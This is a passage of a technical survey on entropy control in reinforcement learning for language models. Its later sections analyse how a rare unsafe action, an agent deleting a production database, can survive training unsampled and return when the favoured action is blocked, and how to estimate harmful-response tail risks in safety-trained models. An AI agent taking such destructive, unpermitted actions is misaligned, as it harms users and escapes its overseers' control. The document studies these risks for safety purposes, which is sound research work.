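With the default $K = 0.4$, a prompt counts as hard when at most 60% of its responses are correct, and as easy otherwise. Correct responses to hard prompts get a positive advantage, wrong responses to easy prompts get a negative one, and all other responses get zero. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets +2.31 instead of GRPO's +1.73, and each wrong one gets 0 instead of −0.58. If 12 are correct, each correct one gets 0 and each wrong one gets −2.31. About 80% of all responses get an advantage of zero.

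Wu and colleagues offer a proof that this baseline limits entropy in both directions. They use the covariance formula, treating a whole response as one action with reward $r$ and baseline $b$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\ln\pi,\ \pi r) + \eta\, b\operatorname{Cov}(\ln\pi,\ \pi)$$

The last covariance is positive, so a higher baseline makes entropy rise more or fall less. Of all baselines between 0 and 1, using 0 on hard prompts would therefore give the lowest entropy, and using 1 on easy prompts would give the highest.

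The argument's formula assumes a logit change of $\eta\pi(a)A(a)$, which is correct only if the advantages average to zero under the policy. With a baseline of 0 or 1 they usually don't. The full expression subtracts the average advantage, which cancels the baseline. For a given prompt, the first update from a batch has the same direction under either baseline when averaged over the groups the policy might sample. Any effect of the choice of baseline on entropy must come from something the proof leaves out, such as repeated updates on the particular responses sampled.

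The measured effects are still substantial. Wu and colleagues added the quantile baseline to several existing methods and tested each version on AIME 2024:

| Method | Accuracy | With quantile baseline | Pass@16 | With quantile baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | 39.7% | 48.2% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 42.4% | 46.0% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| KL-Cov | 44.9% | 44.7% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

With Clip-Higher, accuracy rose by 8.5 points and coverage hardly changed, whereas with KL-Cov coverage rose and accuracy hardly changed. The size of Clip-Higher's accuracy benefit is uncertain, because 8.5 points on a 30-problem test is only two to three problems, and the gain on AIME 2025 was only 2.2 points.

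Another experiment supports the idea that the right correction depends on whether entropy is rising or falling. When the upper clipping limit was 0.28 and entropy tended to explode, removing only the penalties on hard prompts worked nearly as well as the full method. At 0.20, where entropy was at risk of collapsing, removing only the rewards on easy prompts helped more.

### Balancing increases and decreases

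Xu and colleagues try to hold entropy steady with a direct calculation. Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), makes one update per batch. It first estimates how each sampled token's update would change entropy, using a version of the formula by Hao and colleagues. Call the total of the estimated increases $U$ and the total of the decreases $D$. OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

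$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5. The increases grow from 1 to 1.5, the decreases shrink from 3 to 1.5, and the estimated net change is zero. OPEFO has no target level, so it should hold entropy roughly at its current level.

In the experiments, entropy followed a smooth and stable path. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 prompts per batch and 8 responses to each:

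| Method | Updates per batch | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Pass@64, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.1% | 66.5% |
| Clip-Higher | 8 | 49.8% | 63.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 8 | 50.7% | 64.7% |
| KL-Cov | 8 | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4% | 68.4% |

The fair comparison for OPEFO is GRPO with one update per batch, over which it gained 2.3 points in accuracy and 1.9 in pass@64. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it gained 1.8 points in accuracy. Xu and colleagues evaluated the saved version of each model that had the highest average score on the test benchmarks, which tends to inflate every score in the table.

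It is also unclear how the reweighting could produce these gains. The average value of $\lambda$ during training was 0.001, so the decreases exceeded the increases by only about 0.2%. Since $\lambda$ stayed positive, it can't have been large for long. Xu and colleagues tested a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.001 and report that it improved on GRPO with one update per batch. But the GRPO scores in that comparison are from the version with eight updates. GRPO with one update scored 50.1% and the fixed $\lambda$ scored 49.8%, so fixing $\lambda$ did not help.

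GRPO with one update per batch beat Clip-Higher on both measures, even though its entropy dropped to nearly zero, as it did with eight updates. Its learning rate was almost three times as high as in the runs with eight updates, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is another case in which a policy with very low entropy had better coverage than one with higher entropy.

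### Clipping limits that depend on probability

Clip-Higher gives every token the same upper limit, so a token that is already likely also has more room to rise. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the limit depend on the token's current probability $p$:

$$\varepsilon(p) = \alpha p + \beta, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The limit is looser for rare tokens than for common ones. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.3$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can reach about 0.0140 before clipping takes effect, compared with 0.0128 under Clip-Higher. A token that starts at 0.7 can reach only 0.81, compared with 0.90. The approach is called gradient-preserving clipping because the limits determine which tokens still contribute a gradient to the update.

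Applying the rule to the upper limit raises entropy, because it lets the probability of rare tokens in successful responses rise further and holds back the common ones. Applying it to the lower limit reduces entropy, because the probability of rare tokens in failed responses can fall further. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that token updates stopped by the usual upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those stopped by the usual lower limit would mostly have lowered it. Park and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the two limits from experiments with random rewards.

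Chen and colleagues use the two rules to steer entropy along a schedule:

- **Increase, then decrease.** The upper limit starts out dependent on probability and returns to 0.2 by the halfway point. The lower limit then moves from 0.2 to its own probability-dependent form.
- **Decrease, increase, decrease.** The upper limit starts at 0.2 and loosens for rare tokens during the first half, so entropy falls before it recovers. The lower limit changes in the second half.
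- **Oscillation.** Training switches to raising entropy when it drops to 20% of its starting level, and back to lowering it when it passes a ceiling. The ceiling comes down steadily over the run.

They tested the schedules on six mathematics benchmarks. The plain averages of the scores are as follows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6% | 47.8% |
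| Clip-Cov | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Increase, then decrease | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Decrease, increase, decrease | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| Oscillation | 55.1% | 48.4% |

The best of the three schedules beat Clip-Higher by 2.5 points on the first model and by 0.6 on the second. A different schedule was best each time, and choosing it after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it would in practice. On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, all three schedules had higher averages than GRPO, but Chen and colleagues did not run Clip-Higher there. When the first phase took up only 30% or 40% of training, entropy began to fall before it had risen far enough. An even split gave the best validation accuracy.

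### Training for pass@k

If developers want coverage, they can reward it directly instead of hoping that higher entropy will produce it. In pass@k training, a set of $K$ responses earns the reward if at least one of them is correct. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show how this changes the update. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the gradient of pass@K is

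$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}K = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $K$ and by the chance that $K-1$ attempts all fail. With $K = 8$, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets 7.5 times its ordinary weight. At a success rate of 50% the weight is one sixteenth, and at 90% it is less than one millionth. Training therefore shifts weight from problems the model can already solve to those it rarely solves.

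In practice, the algorithm estimates the chance of failure from the other responses in the group. In a group of 16 with $K = 8$, if only one response is correct, it keeps its full weight. If 4 are correct, the factor drops to 0.12 for the correct responses and 0.05 for the wrong ones. If 10 are correct, any 8 responses include at least two correct ones, so the group contributes nothing.

Zhipeng Chen and colleagues (not the group behind gradient-preserving clipping) instead multiply GRPO's advantages for correct and wrong responses by the same factor. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that for large groups this amounts to maximising $\frac{2}{K}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}K}$, which rises whenever pass@K does. They note that both versions improve pass@K. Both can also discard useful training signal on problems of medium difficulty, so Zhipeng Chen and colleagues mix the new advantages with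 the ordinary ones.

Pass@k training changes how much each problem counts, but for any one problem the expected update points in the same direction as in ordinary training. It doesn't reward a second way of solving a problem over the first. It also can't help with a problem that no response in the group solves, because all the rewards are equal.

### Which rare tokens each method raises

The methods differ most in how they affect tokens that are currently improbable. The table covers only direct effects, because any update can also change the probabilities of other tokens through the shared weights or by lowering the probability of a common token.

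| Method | Rare token that no rollout contained | Rare token in a successful rollout | Rare token in a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Rises | Rises more | Falls less |
| KL penalty over the whole vocabulary | Moves towards its reference probability | Moves towards its reference probability | Moves towards its reference probability |
| Clip-Higher | No effect | Can rise further | Falls as usual |
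| Clip-Cov | No effect | Rises as usual | Sometimes escapes the penalty |
| KL-Cov | No effect | Rises as usual | Often falls less |
| Quantile baseline | No effect | Rises on hard prompts only | Falls on easy prompts only |
| OPEFO, when entropy is falling | No effect | Rises more | Falls less |
| Probability-dependent clipping | No effect | Can rise further when the upper limit is loose | Can fall further when the lower limit is loose |
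| Pass@k training | No effect | Rises more on hard prompts, not on solved ones | Falls on hard prompts, not on solved ones |

Only the entropy bonus raises the probability of rare tokens in general, and it acts only at positions that some rollout reached. The KL penalty can restore a token that training has made rarer than it was in the reference policy, but only if the penalty is computed over the whole vocabulary. The usual estimate uses only sampled tokens, so it doesn't directly restore unsampled ones. The remaining methods change how strongly training rewards or penalises sampled tokens, and affect unsampled tokens only indirectly.

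The last column matters for the agent that deletes a database. In the earlier example of one penalised deletion in a group of 16, the quantile baseline changes the deletion's advantage from −3.87 to −4.13. If a single token with a probability of one in 100,000 started the deletion, its covariance score would be about 43. That is above Clip-Cov's range, so Clip-Cov would leave the penalty in place, but KL-Cov would probably select the token and limit the drop in its probability. Pass@8 training would not penalise the deletion, because any 8 of the 16 rollouts include a success.

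## What happens to an unsafe branch that training never samples

Ordinary GRPO does nothing directly to a token that no rollout contained, and neither do most methods for controlling entropy. An unsafe branch could therefore survive training that seems to have eliminated it, almost never appearing in ordinary use but returning when circumstances change. This argument assumes that reinforcement learning directly rewards or penalises only what it samples. It also assumes that as the policy narrows, unsampled behaviour becomes rare because other behaviour becomes more common, without being penalised itself. Finally, it assumes that penalties for the unsafe behaviour that training does sample don't generalise well enough to cover the rest.

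### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded and amplified | Rollouts enter the branch and score above their group's average | Raises its probability |
| Penalised | Rollouts enter the branch and score below their group's average | Lowers its probability |
| Unsampled | No rollout enters the branch | None |
| Removed | The branch's probability stays negligible under every condition of use considered | Depends on how it became negligible |

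"Removed" describes the trained model, while the other labels describe what happened during training. To show that a branch has been removed, a developer has to test the model with changed prompts, higher temperatures and blocked alternatives. These tests may still elicit a branch that training penalised, and may fail to elicit one that training never sampled.

A rollout can also enter the branch without consequence. If the grader checks only whether a program works and every rollout in a group succeeds, a deletion along the way goes unpenalised. Adding a penalty for deletion to the reward might not help if the developer leaves the filter in *DAPO* unchanged. That filter discards every prompt whose responses all have the correct answer, so it would discard this group and the penalty with it.

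### How often training samples a rare branch

*DAPO* uses 8,192 rollouts per step, so 1,000 steps would produce about 8.2 million. If every rollout gives the agent a chance to delete a database and it does so once in 100,000 rollouts, the expected number of deletions is about 82. At one in 10 million, the expected number is 0.8, and there is a 44% chance that training samples none.

Many of the 82 penalties could come before entropy collapses, but the real number would be lower because each penalty makes another deletion less likely. If each penalty cut the deletion rate by a fifth, training would sample only about 14 deletions in 1,000 steps. The rate would still end at about one in 2 million, so training would have worked well. If the grader instead rewards deletions as successes, each sampled deletion can make the next one more likely.

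The collapse may also come too early for many sightings. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, the first 200 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the total loss of entropy. At 16 gradient steps per batch, as in *DAPO*, 200 steps would use 12.5 batches, or about 102,000 rollouts. On average, these would contain one deletion. (*DAPO*'s full recipe prevented the collapse, so this combines figures from different runs.)

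The objection is weaker still for a branch that depends on a particular prompt. Suppose the agent deletes the database with a probability of 0.001, but only on one of the 17,000 training prompts. If that prompt comes up ten times, with 16 responses each time, the chance that none of the 160 responses contains a deletion is $0.999^{160}$, or 85%. The deletion rate averaged over the training set is about one in 17 million, but a customer whose work resembles that prompt would face a rate of one in 1,000.

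More rollouts per prompt would make training more likely to sample the deletion. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *ProRL*, raised the number from 16 to 512 to improve exploration. Over ten groups, the same increase would reduce the chance of never sampling the deletion from 85% to 0.6%.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive how often a group changes the policy while missing a rare kind of correct response. If the success rate is $\mu$, the rare kind has probability $\tau$ and the group has $G$ responses, the probability is

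$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the chance that the group contains no response of the rare kind. The other two terms subtract the chance that the group contains none and its responses are all correct or all wrong, because such a group produces no update. The formula applies to a deletion if the grader counts it as a success.

With a success rate of 50% and a rare kind at 1%, the chance that a group produces an update but contains no sample of the rare kind is 49% for groups of 2, 85% for groups of 16 and 0.6% for groups of 512. Groups of 2 miss the rare kind most often, but about half of them produce no update. For a deletion that occurs once in 100,000 samples, the chance is 99.98% for groups of 16 and still 99.5% for groups of 512. Larger groups help with branches that are moderately rare on a given prompt, but they do little for extremely rare ones.

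### How a branch becomes rarer without a penalty

Suppose an agent chooses its favoured action, which is safe, with a probability of 0.7 and an unsafe action with a probability of 0.0001. Other safe actions share the rest. Training then raises the favoured action to 0.99. In a tabular policy where only the favoured action's logit changes, all other actions shrink in proportion, and the unsafe one falls to

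$$0.0001 \times \frac{1-0.99}{1-0.7} \approx 0.0000033$$

This is a thirty-fold fall, from one in 10,000 to one in 300,000, even though training never sampled the unsafe action. After the same fall, a branch that started at one in 100,000 would be sampled fewer than three times per 1,000 steps, down from 82.

In practice, the logits of unsampled actions do change a little. Plyusov and colleagues, using a framework from *BroRL*, give the change in one simplified update as

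$$\Delta z_i = \frac{\eta}{G}\,p_i\,(R_i - S), \qquad S = \sum_{j\ \text{sampled}} p_j R_j$$

where $p_i$ is the action's probability and $R_i$ its reward, which is zero for unsampled actions. An unsampled action's logit therefore moves by an amount proportional to its own probability.

For example, suppose a group contains the favoured action, with probability 0.7 and reward 1, and another action with probability 0.2 and reward −1. Then $S$ is 0.5. Suppose also that the unsampled actions are a safe one with probability 0.0999 and the unsafe one with probability 0.0001. By the earlier first-order formula for probabilities, the unsafe action's probability falls by a fraction of about $0.18\,\eta/G$. Only about one part in 3,600 of this fall comes from the change in its own logit, and the rest comes from changes in the other actions' logits.

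The same mechanism can make an unsafe branch more likely. Liu and colleagues point out that the logits of unsampled actions rise when $S$ is negative. If the rewards in the example were reversed, so that the favoured action failed, the unsafe action's probability would increase by about $0.18\,\eta/G$ instead. Training on hard problems, where the policy's most likely answer is usually wrong, can therefore raise the probability of unsafe behaviour it has never sampled.

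Experiments with correct answers support the general mechanism. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. Training raised the total probability of correct actions at every group size. At intermediate group sizes, however, the correct actions that became less likely had together started with most of that probability.

In language models, they found that groups of 8 responses gave higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than groups of 2, but lower pass@256. They then reduced the weight of groups in which most responses succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. So some of the drop in pass@256 probably came from repeatedly reinforcing common solutions.

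*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) tracked words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" during GRPO training. Early in training, the policy sometimes sampled these words when their probability was low, but such samples disappeared as training went on. However, training may have penalised some of these words when they occurred in wrong answers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of other tokens gaining probability.

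### Blocking the favoured action

The thirty-fold fall in the example would make ordinary use safer, since a million runs would produce about 3 unsafe actions instead of 100. But this benefit depends on the favoured action being available.

Suppose a permission setting blocks the favoured action and the agent chooses among the remaining ones. The chance that it takes the unsafe action is

$$\frac{0.0001}{1-0.7} \approx \frac{0.0000033}{1-0.99} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}000}$$

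The left-hand side is the chance before training, and the middle expression is the chance afterwards. Training has not changed what the agent does when it can't take its favoured action. If a setting blocked the favoured action in 1% of a million runs, those 10,000 runs would produce about 3 unsafe actions, as many as the other 990,000 combined.

If training had also penalized the unsafe action, lowering its logit by 5, its chance under blocking would have been about one in 445,000 instead of one in 3,000. A developer who can estimate this chance before and after training could look for that difference, but ordinary runs would show few unsafe actions either way.

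Sampling at a higher temperature can also bring the branch back. Suppose that after training, almost all of the remaining 1% of probability belongs to one other safe action. At a temperature of 2, the unsafe action's probability rises from one in 300,000 to about one in 600.

These results are derived rather than measured. They assume a tabular policy in which training changes only the favoured action's logit, and an agent that chooses again in the same context. Ordinary policy-gradient training would also lower the logits of the other safe actions if they scored worse than the favoured one. It would lower them more than the logit of the rarer unsafe action, because the changes are proportional to each action's probability. The agent would then become more likely to choose the unsafe action when the favoured one is blocked.

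The size of the increase depends on the number of alternatives. If one safe alternative held nearly all the remaining 30% before training, the chance of the unsafe action under blocking would rise from one in 3,000 to about one in 460. If 30 equally likely alternatives shared that 30%, it would rise only to about one in 2,700. These figures assume that the update follows its average direction and that the unsafe action scores the same as the other alternatives.

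A real agent would usually get an error message after a blocked action, which would change the context. If training included many such errors and rewarded sensible responses to them, the agent might handle the block safely. Otherwise, its behaviour would depend on earlier training and on what carried over from other tasks. The derivation shows that a low probability in normal use needn't mean a low probability when an action is blocked, but it can't predict how a particular agent will behave.

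### Do penalties generalise?

The best objection to this argument is that a language model's outputs, unlike a tabular policy's, all depend on the same weights. A penalty for one way of deleting a database should therefore also affect similar ways that training never sampled. If penalties generalise widely enough, a few penalised samples could suppress the whole branch.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one response changes the probability of another. For a single token, a small update on input $x_u$ and output $y_u$ changes the log-probabilities for another input $x_o$ by approximately

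$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

The term $\mathcal{G}$ gives the direction and strength of the push on the trained example. The term $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly weight changes affect the network's outputs for the two inputs, and so how much of the push carries over. The term $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Penalizing one response should therefore also make similar responses less likely, but to a lesser degree.

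They tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses written in advance. They used 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets and models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, they measured the probabilities of other responses to 500 of the prompts, including rephrased responses that the models never trained on.

The rejected responses lost probability fastest. Their rephrased versions also lost probability, and did so faster than rephrased versions of the preferred responses did. This suggests that the penalty generalised to other wordings, though training was also pushing the probability of the preferred responses up, which could explain part of the difference.

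*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers more tentative support. In its analysis of DPO, learning from rejected responses had no clear effect on how the model behaved on data similar to the training set, but later in training it helped shape the model's behaviour on different data. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

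A rephrased sentence is an easy case, however. The network may represent two ways of deleting a database quite differently, because similarity in the network doesn't necessarily match similarity in meaning. In their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland found that the models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed widely.

Penalties can also affect responses they were not meant to discourage. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong responses in GRPO can leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools and shows that the effect is stronger when the wrong response has a low probability and when the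 network represents it similarly to a correct one.

Both conditions could hold for database deletion. The command that destroys a production database may differ by one word from the command that removes a temporary table. Penalising the first command might therefore make the agent reluctant to clean up temporary tables, but leave it about as likely to delete the database through the cloud provider. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on DPO and GRPO described here didn't penalise one unsafe action and then measure another that training had not sampled. They show that penalties generalise to some extent, but not whether they generalise enough for safety. This claim has the least direct evidence of the three in the argument.

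### What penalising a rare action does to the others

When Ren and Sutherland trained with DPO, the probabilities of nearly all the responses they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. They found that the lost probability went to responses the model already favoured. They summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred responses, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

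They call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in a simple classifier with a softmax output. If training penalises action $y$ with strength $c$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_y = -c\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = c\,p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

Every other action's logit rises in proportion to that action's current probability, so the logit of the most likely of them rises most. That action's probability always increases, while less likely actions can lose probability even though their logits rise. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and describes the result as a rich-get-richer dynamic.

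Suppose an agent has a favoured safe action, another safe action and two ways of deleting a database. Training samples only the first way and penalises it with a strength of 1:

| Action | Before | After | Before, favoured action blocked | After, favoured action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured safe action | 90% | 95.2% | – | – |
| Other safe action | 9.98% | 4.74% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Deletion by database command (penalised) | 0.01% | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 0.033% |
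| Deletion through cloud provider (unsampled) | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.1% | 0.091% |

The penalised deletion started with a probability of only 0.01%, but the favoured action gained more than 5 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from the other safe action. The unsampled deletion became less than half as likely, but its probability when something blocks the favoured action hardly changed, falling from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,100. This tabular policy has no shared weights through which the penalty could generalise to the unsampled deletion, yet it would seem to have done so if the developer looked only at ordinary runs.

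Ren and Sutherland found that squeezing is worse when the penalised response is unlikely and when the model's probabilities are already concentrated. In a similar classifier, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the extreme squeezing caused by penalising an unlikely response. Hao and colleagues use the term "suppression" for penalising an unlikely token. Entropy collapse makes more responses unlikely and concentrates the model's probabilities, so a penalty late in training may narrow the policy more than an early one.

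The favoured action gains probability whether or not it is good. If an agent's most common action were also unsafe, penalising a rarer unsafe action would tend to reinforce the common one. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) makes a related argument that squeezing might let a penalty encourage a mistake when training agents. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that a badly placed penalty can also affect other prompts.

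It isn't clear how strong squeezing is in GRPO. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a classifier with fixed features, and their experiments used small models and responses written in advance. GRPO penalises responses that the policy has just produced, which are usually more likely, and Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing in that case. A rare unsafe action is an exception, because it remains unlikely even when the policy samples it. The penalty in the table is also much stronger than a typical single update.

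Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing by training the model, before DPO, to produce the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. DPO then penalized responses that were already likely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a normally trained model 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude. Few developers would want to train an agent to take unsafe actions such as deleting databases, but they could start some episodes in hazardous states so that the agent samples unsafe actions more often.

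### How GRPO hides severity

If a developer expects only a few sightings of a dangerous action, one natural response is to make the penalty for each sighting very large. In standard GRPO this doesn't work. Suppose 15 rollouts in a group of 16 receive the same reward $r$, and one that deletes the database receives $r - c$. The group's mean is $r - c/16$ and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{15}/16$, so the deletion's advantage is

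$$\hat{A} = \frac{-15c/16}{c\sqrt{15}/16} = -\sqrt{15} \approx -3.87$$

The penalty $c$ cancels. Deleting a production database with a penalty of 1,000 has the same advantage as leaving behind a temporary file with a penalty of 0.1. (This uses the population formula for the standard deviation, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. With the sample formula the advantage is −3.75, again whatever the penalty.)

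How much training each violation receives then depends on how often it occurs. If the agent leaves behind a temporary file in one run out of 100 and deletes a database in one out of 100,000, training penalizes the leftover file 1,000 times as often as the deletion. Each penalty has about the same strength when the violation is the only one in its group.

When the other rewards in the group differ, a larger penalty does have some effect, but it also drowns out the task. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts succeed and earn 1, the other 8 fail and earn 0, and one of the successful rollouts deletes the database:

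| Penalty for deletion | Advantage of the deletion | Advantage of other successes | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.88 | +1.13 | −0.88 |
| 10 | −3.79 | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| 100 | −3.87 | +0.28 | +0.24 |

With a penalty of 1, the deletion counts the same as an ordinary failure. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the deletion's advantage, but it makes training reward failed responses almost as much as successful ones.

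Some methods for preserving rare solutions also weaken the penalty for rare failures. Plyusov and colleagues multiply a group's advantages by $(1-\hat\mu)^\gamma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of correct responses. With $\gamma = 1$, if the deletion is scored as the only failure among 16 rollouts, its advantage shrinks from −3.87 to −0.24.

A simple way to restore severity is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a method called Dr. GRPO, though its reason was that the division gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than prompts of medium difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weight for large groups as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%.

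Without the division, a lone deletion has an advantage of $-15c/16$, which is −0.94 for a penalty of 1 and −94 for a penalty of 100. The developer can therefore make a severe violation count for more, but has to choose the penalty carefully, because a penalty of 1 is only about a quarter as strong as in GRPO. Very large penalties may still have less effect than intended, because AdamW rescales each weight's update and developers often cap the size of the gradient.

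*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but applies it to the task reward and the safety cost separately, then combines the two normalised scores with weights that add up to one. In the example with 8 successes and 8 failures, equal weights would give the deletion an advantage of −1.44, the other successes +0.63 and the failures −0.37, so the penalty no longer erases the difference between success and failure.

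They tested this method in a grid with lava on a fifth of its squares, in a driving simulation and on mathematics problems. They report that it kept to the specified limits better than combining the scores before normalising, and that it maintained or improved task performance.

The method automatically raises the weight of the safety penalty when the rate of violations exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it when the rate falls below that limit. In the lava grid, the limit was 1%. An agent that deleted a database in one run out of 100,000 would be well within the same limit, so the method would keep reducing the weight of the penalty.

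## Harmful responses that remain in safety-trained models

Giving a model the same prompt thousands of times can show whether harmful behaviour survives training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with five openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

### Ten thousand responses to each request

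The test used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Angell and colleagues sent each request as written, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, they collected one response by greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1. A smaller language model scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

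| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This is an increase from 1 request to 56 for Olmo-3-7B, and from 5 to about 230 for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is pass@10,000, but counting harmful responses instead of correct ones.

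The two columns differ in both temperature and number of responses, so temperature may explain some of the increase. But in all five models, the number of requests with a harmful response kept growing as the researchers drew more samples at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request and less safe beyond that, so a test with few samples can rank two models in the wrong order.

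Even with 10,000 samples, the rate of harmful responses to a single request is uncertain. If exactly one response is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. If none is harmful, the rate could still be as high as one in 3,300, so we can't conclude that Olmo-3-7B would always refuse the other 257 requests.

### Importance sampling

This test took more than 15 million responses. To get similar estimates from far fewer, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They drew responses from a proposal model, which is a version of the tested model that is more likely to produce harm, and then corrected for the difference:

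$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of response $y_i$ under the tested model and $q$ its probability under the proposal model. The term $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise. If the proposal model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain response, that response turns up 1,000 times too often, so it counts for only a thousandth as much. The correction is exact on average, because

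$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y)$$

and the right-hand side is the probability of a harmful response. This only works if the proposal model gives some probability to every response that the tested model could give.

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. Then 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. If half of the proposal model's responses are harmful, 500 samples from it contain about 250 harmful responses, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is then $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the result. The proposal model should therefore stay close to the tested model while still producing enough harmful responses.

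On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 weighted samples generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across all their tests. They also used it to estimate how often two models flattered users or invented facts, with 20 harmless questions for each trait. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it had a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

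These comparisons can only confirm rates that ordinary sampling can detect. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful response among the 10,000. Some of their estimates are far too small to check this way, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Such an estimate may well understate the true rate, since the proposal model may rarely produce the kind of harmful response that the tested model is most likely to give. Their version of the method also requires access to the model's weights.

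### Errors by the judge

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model look dangerous. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 responses is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

That is almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B and more than twice the result for Phi-4.

False alarms matter more the rarer the behaviour is. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of responses is harmful, and the judge catches a share $t$ of these but also flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of flagged responses that are really harmful is

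$$\frac{t\alpha}{t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)}$$

If the judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, about half its flags are correct when one response in 10,000 is harmful. When one in a million is harmful, only about 1% are correct.

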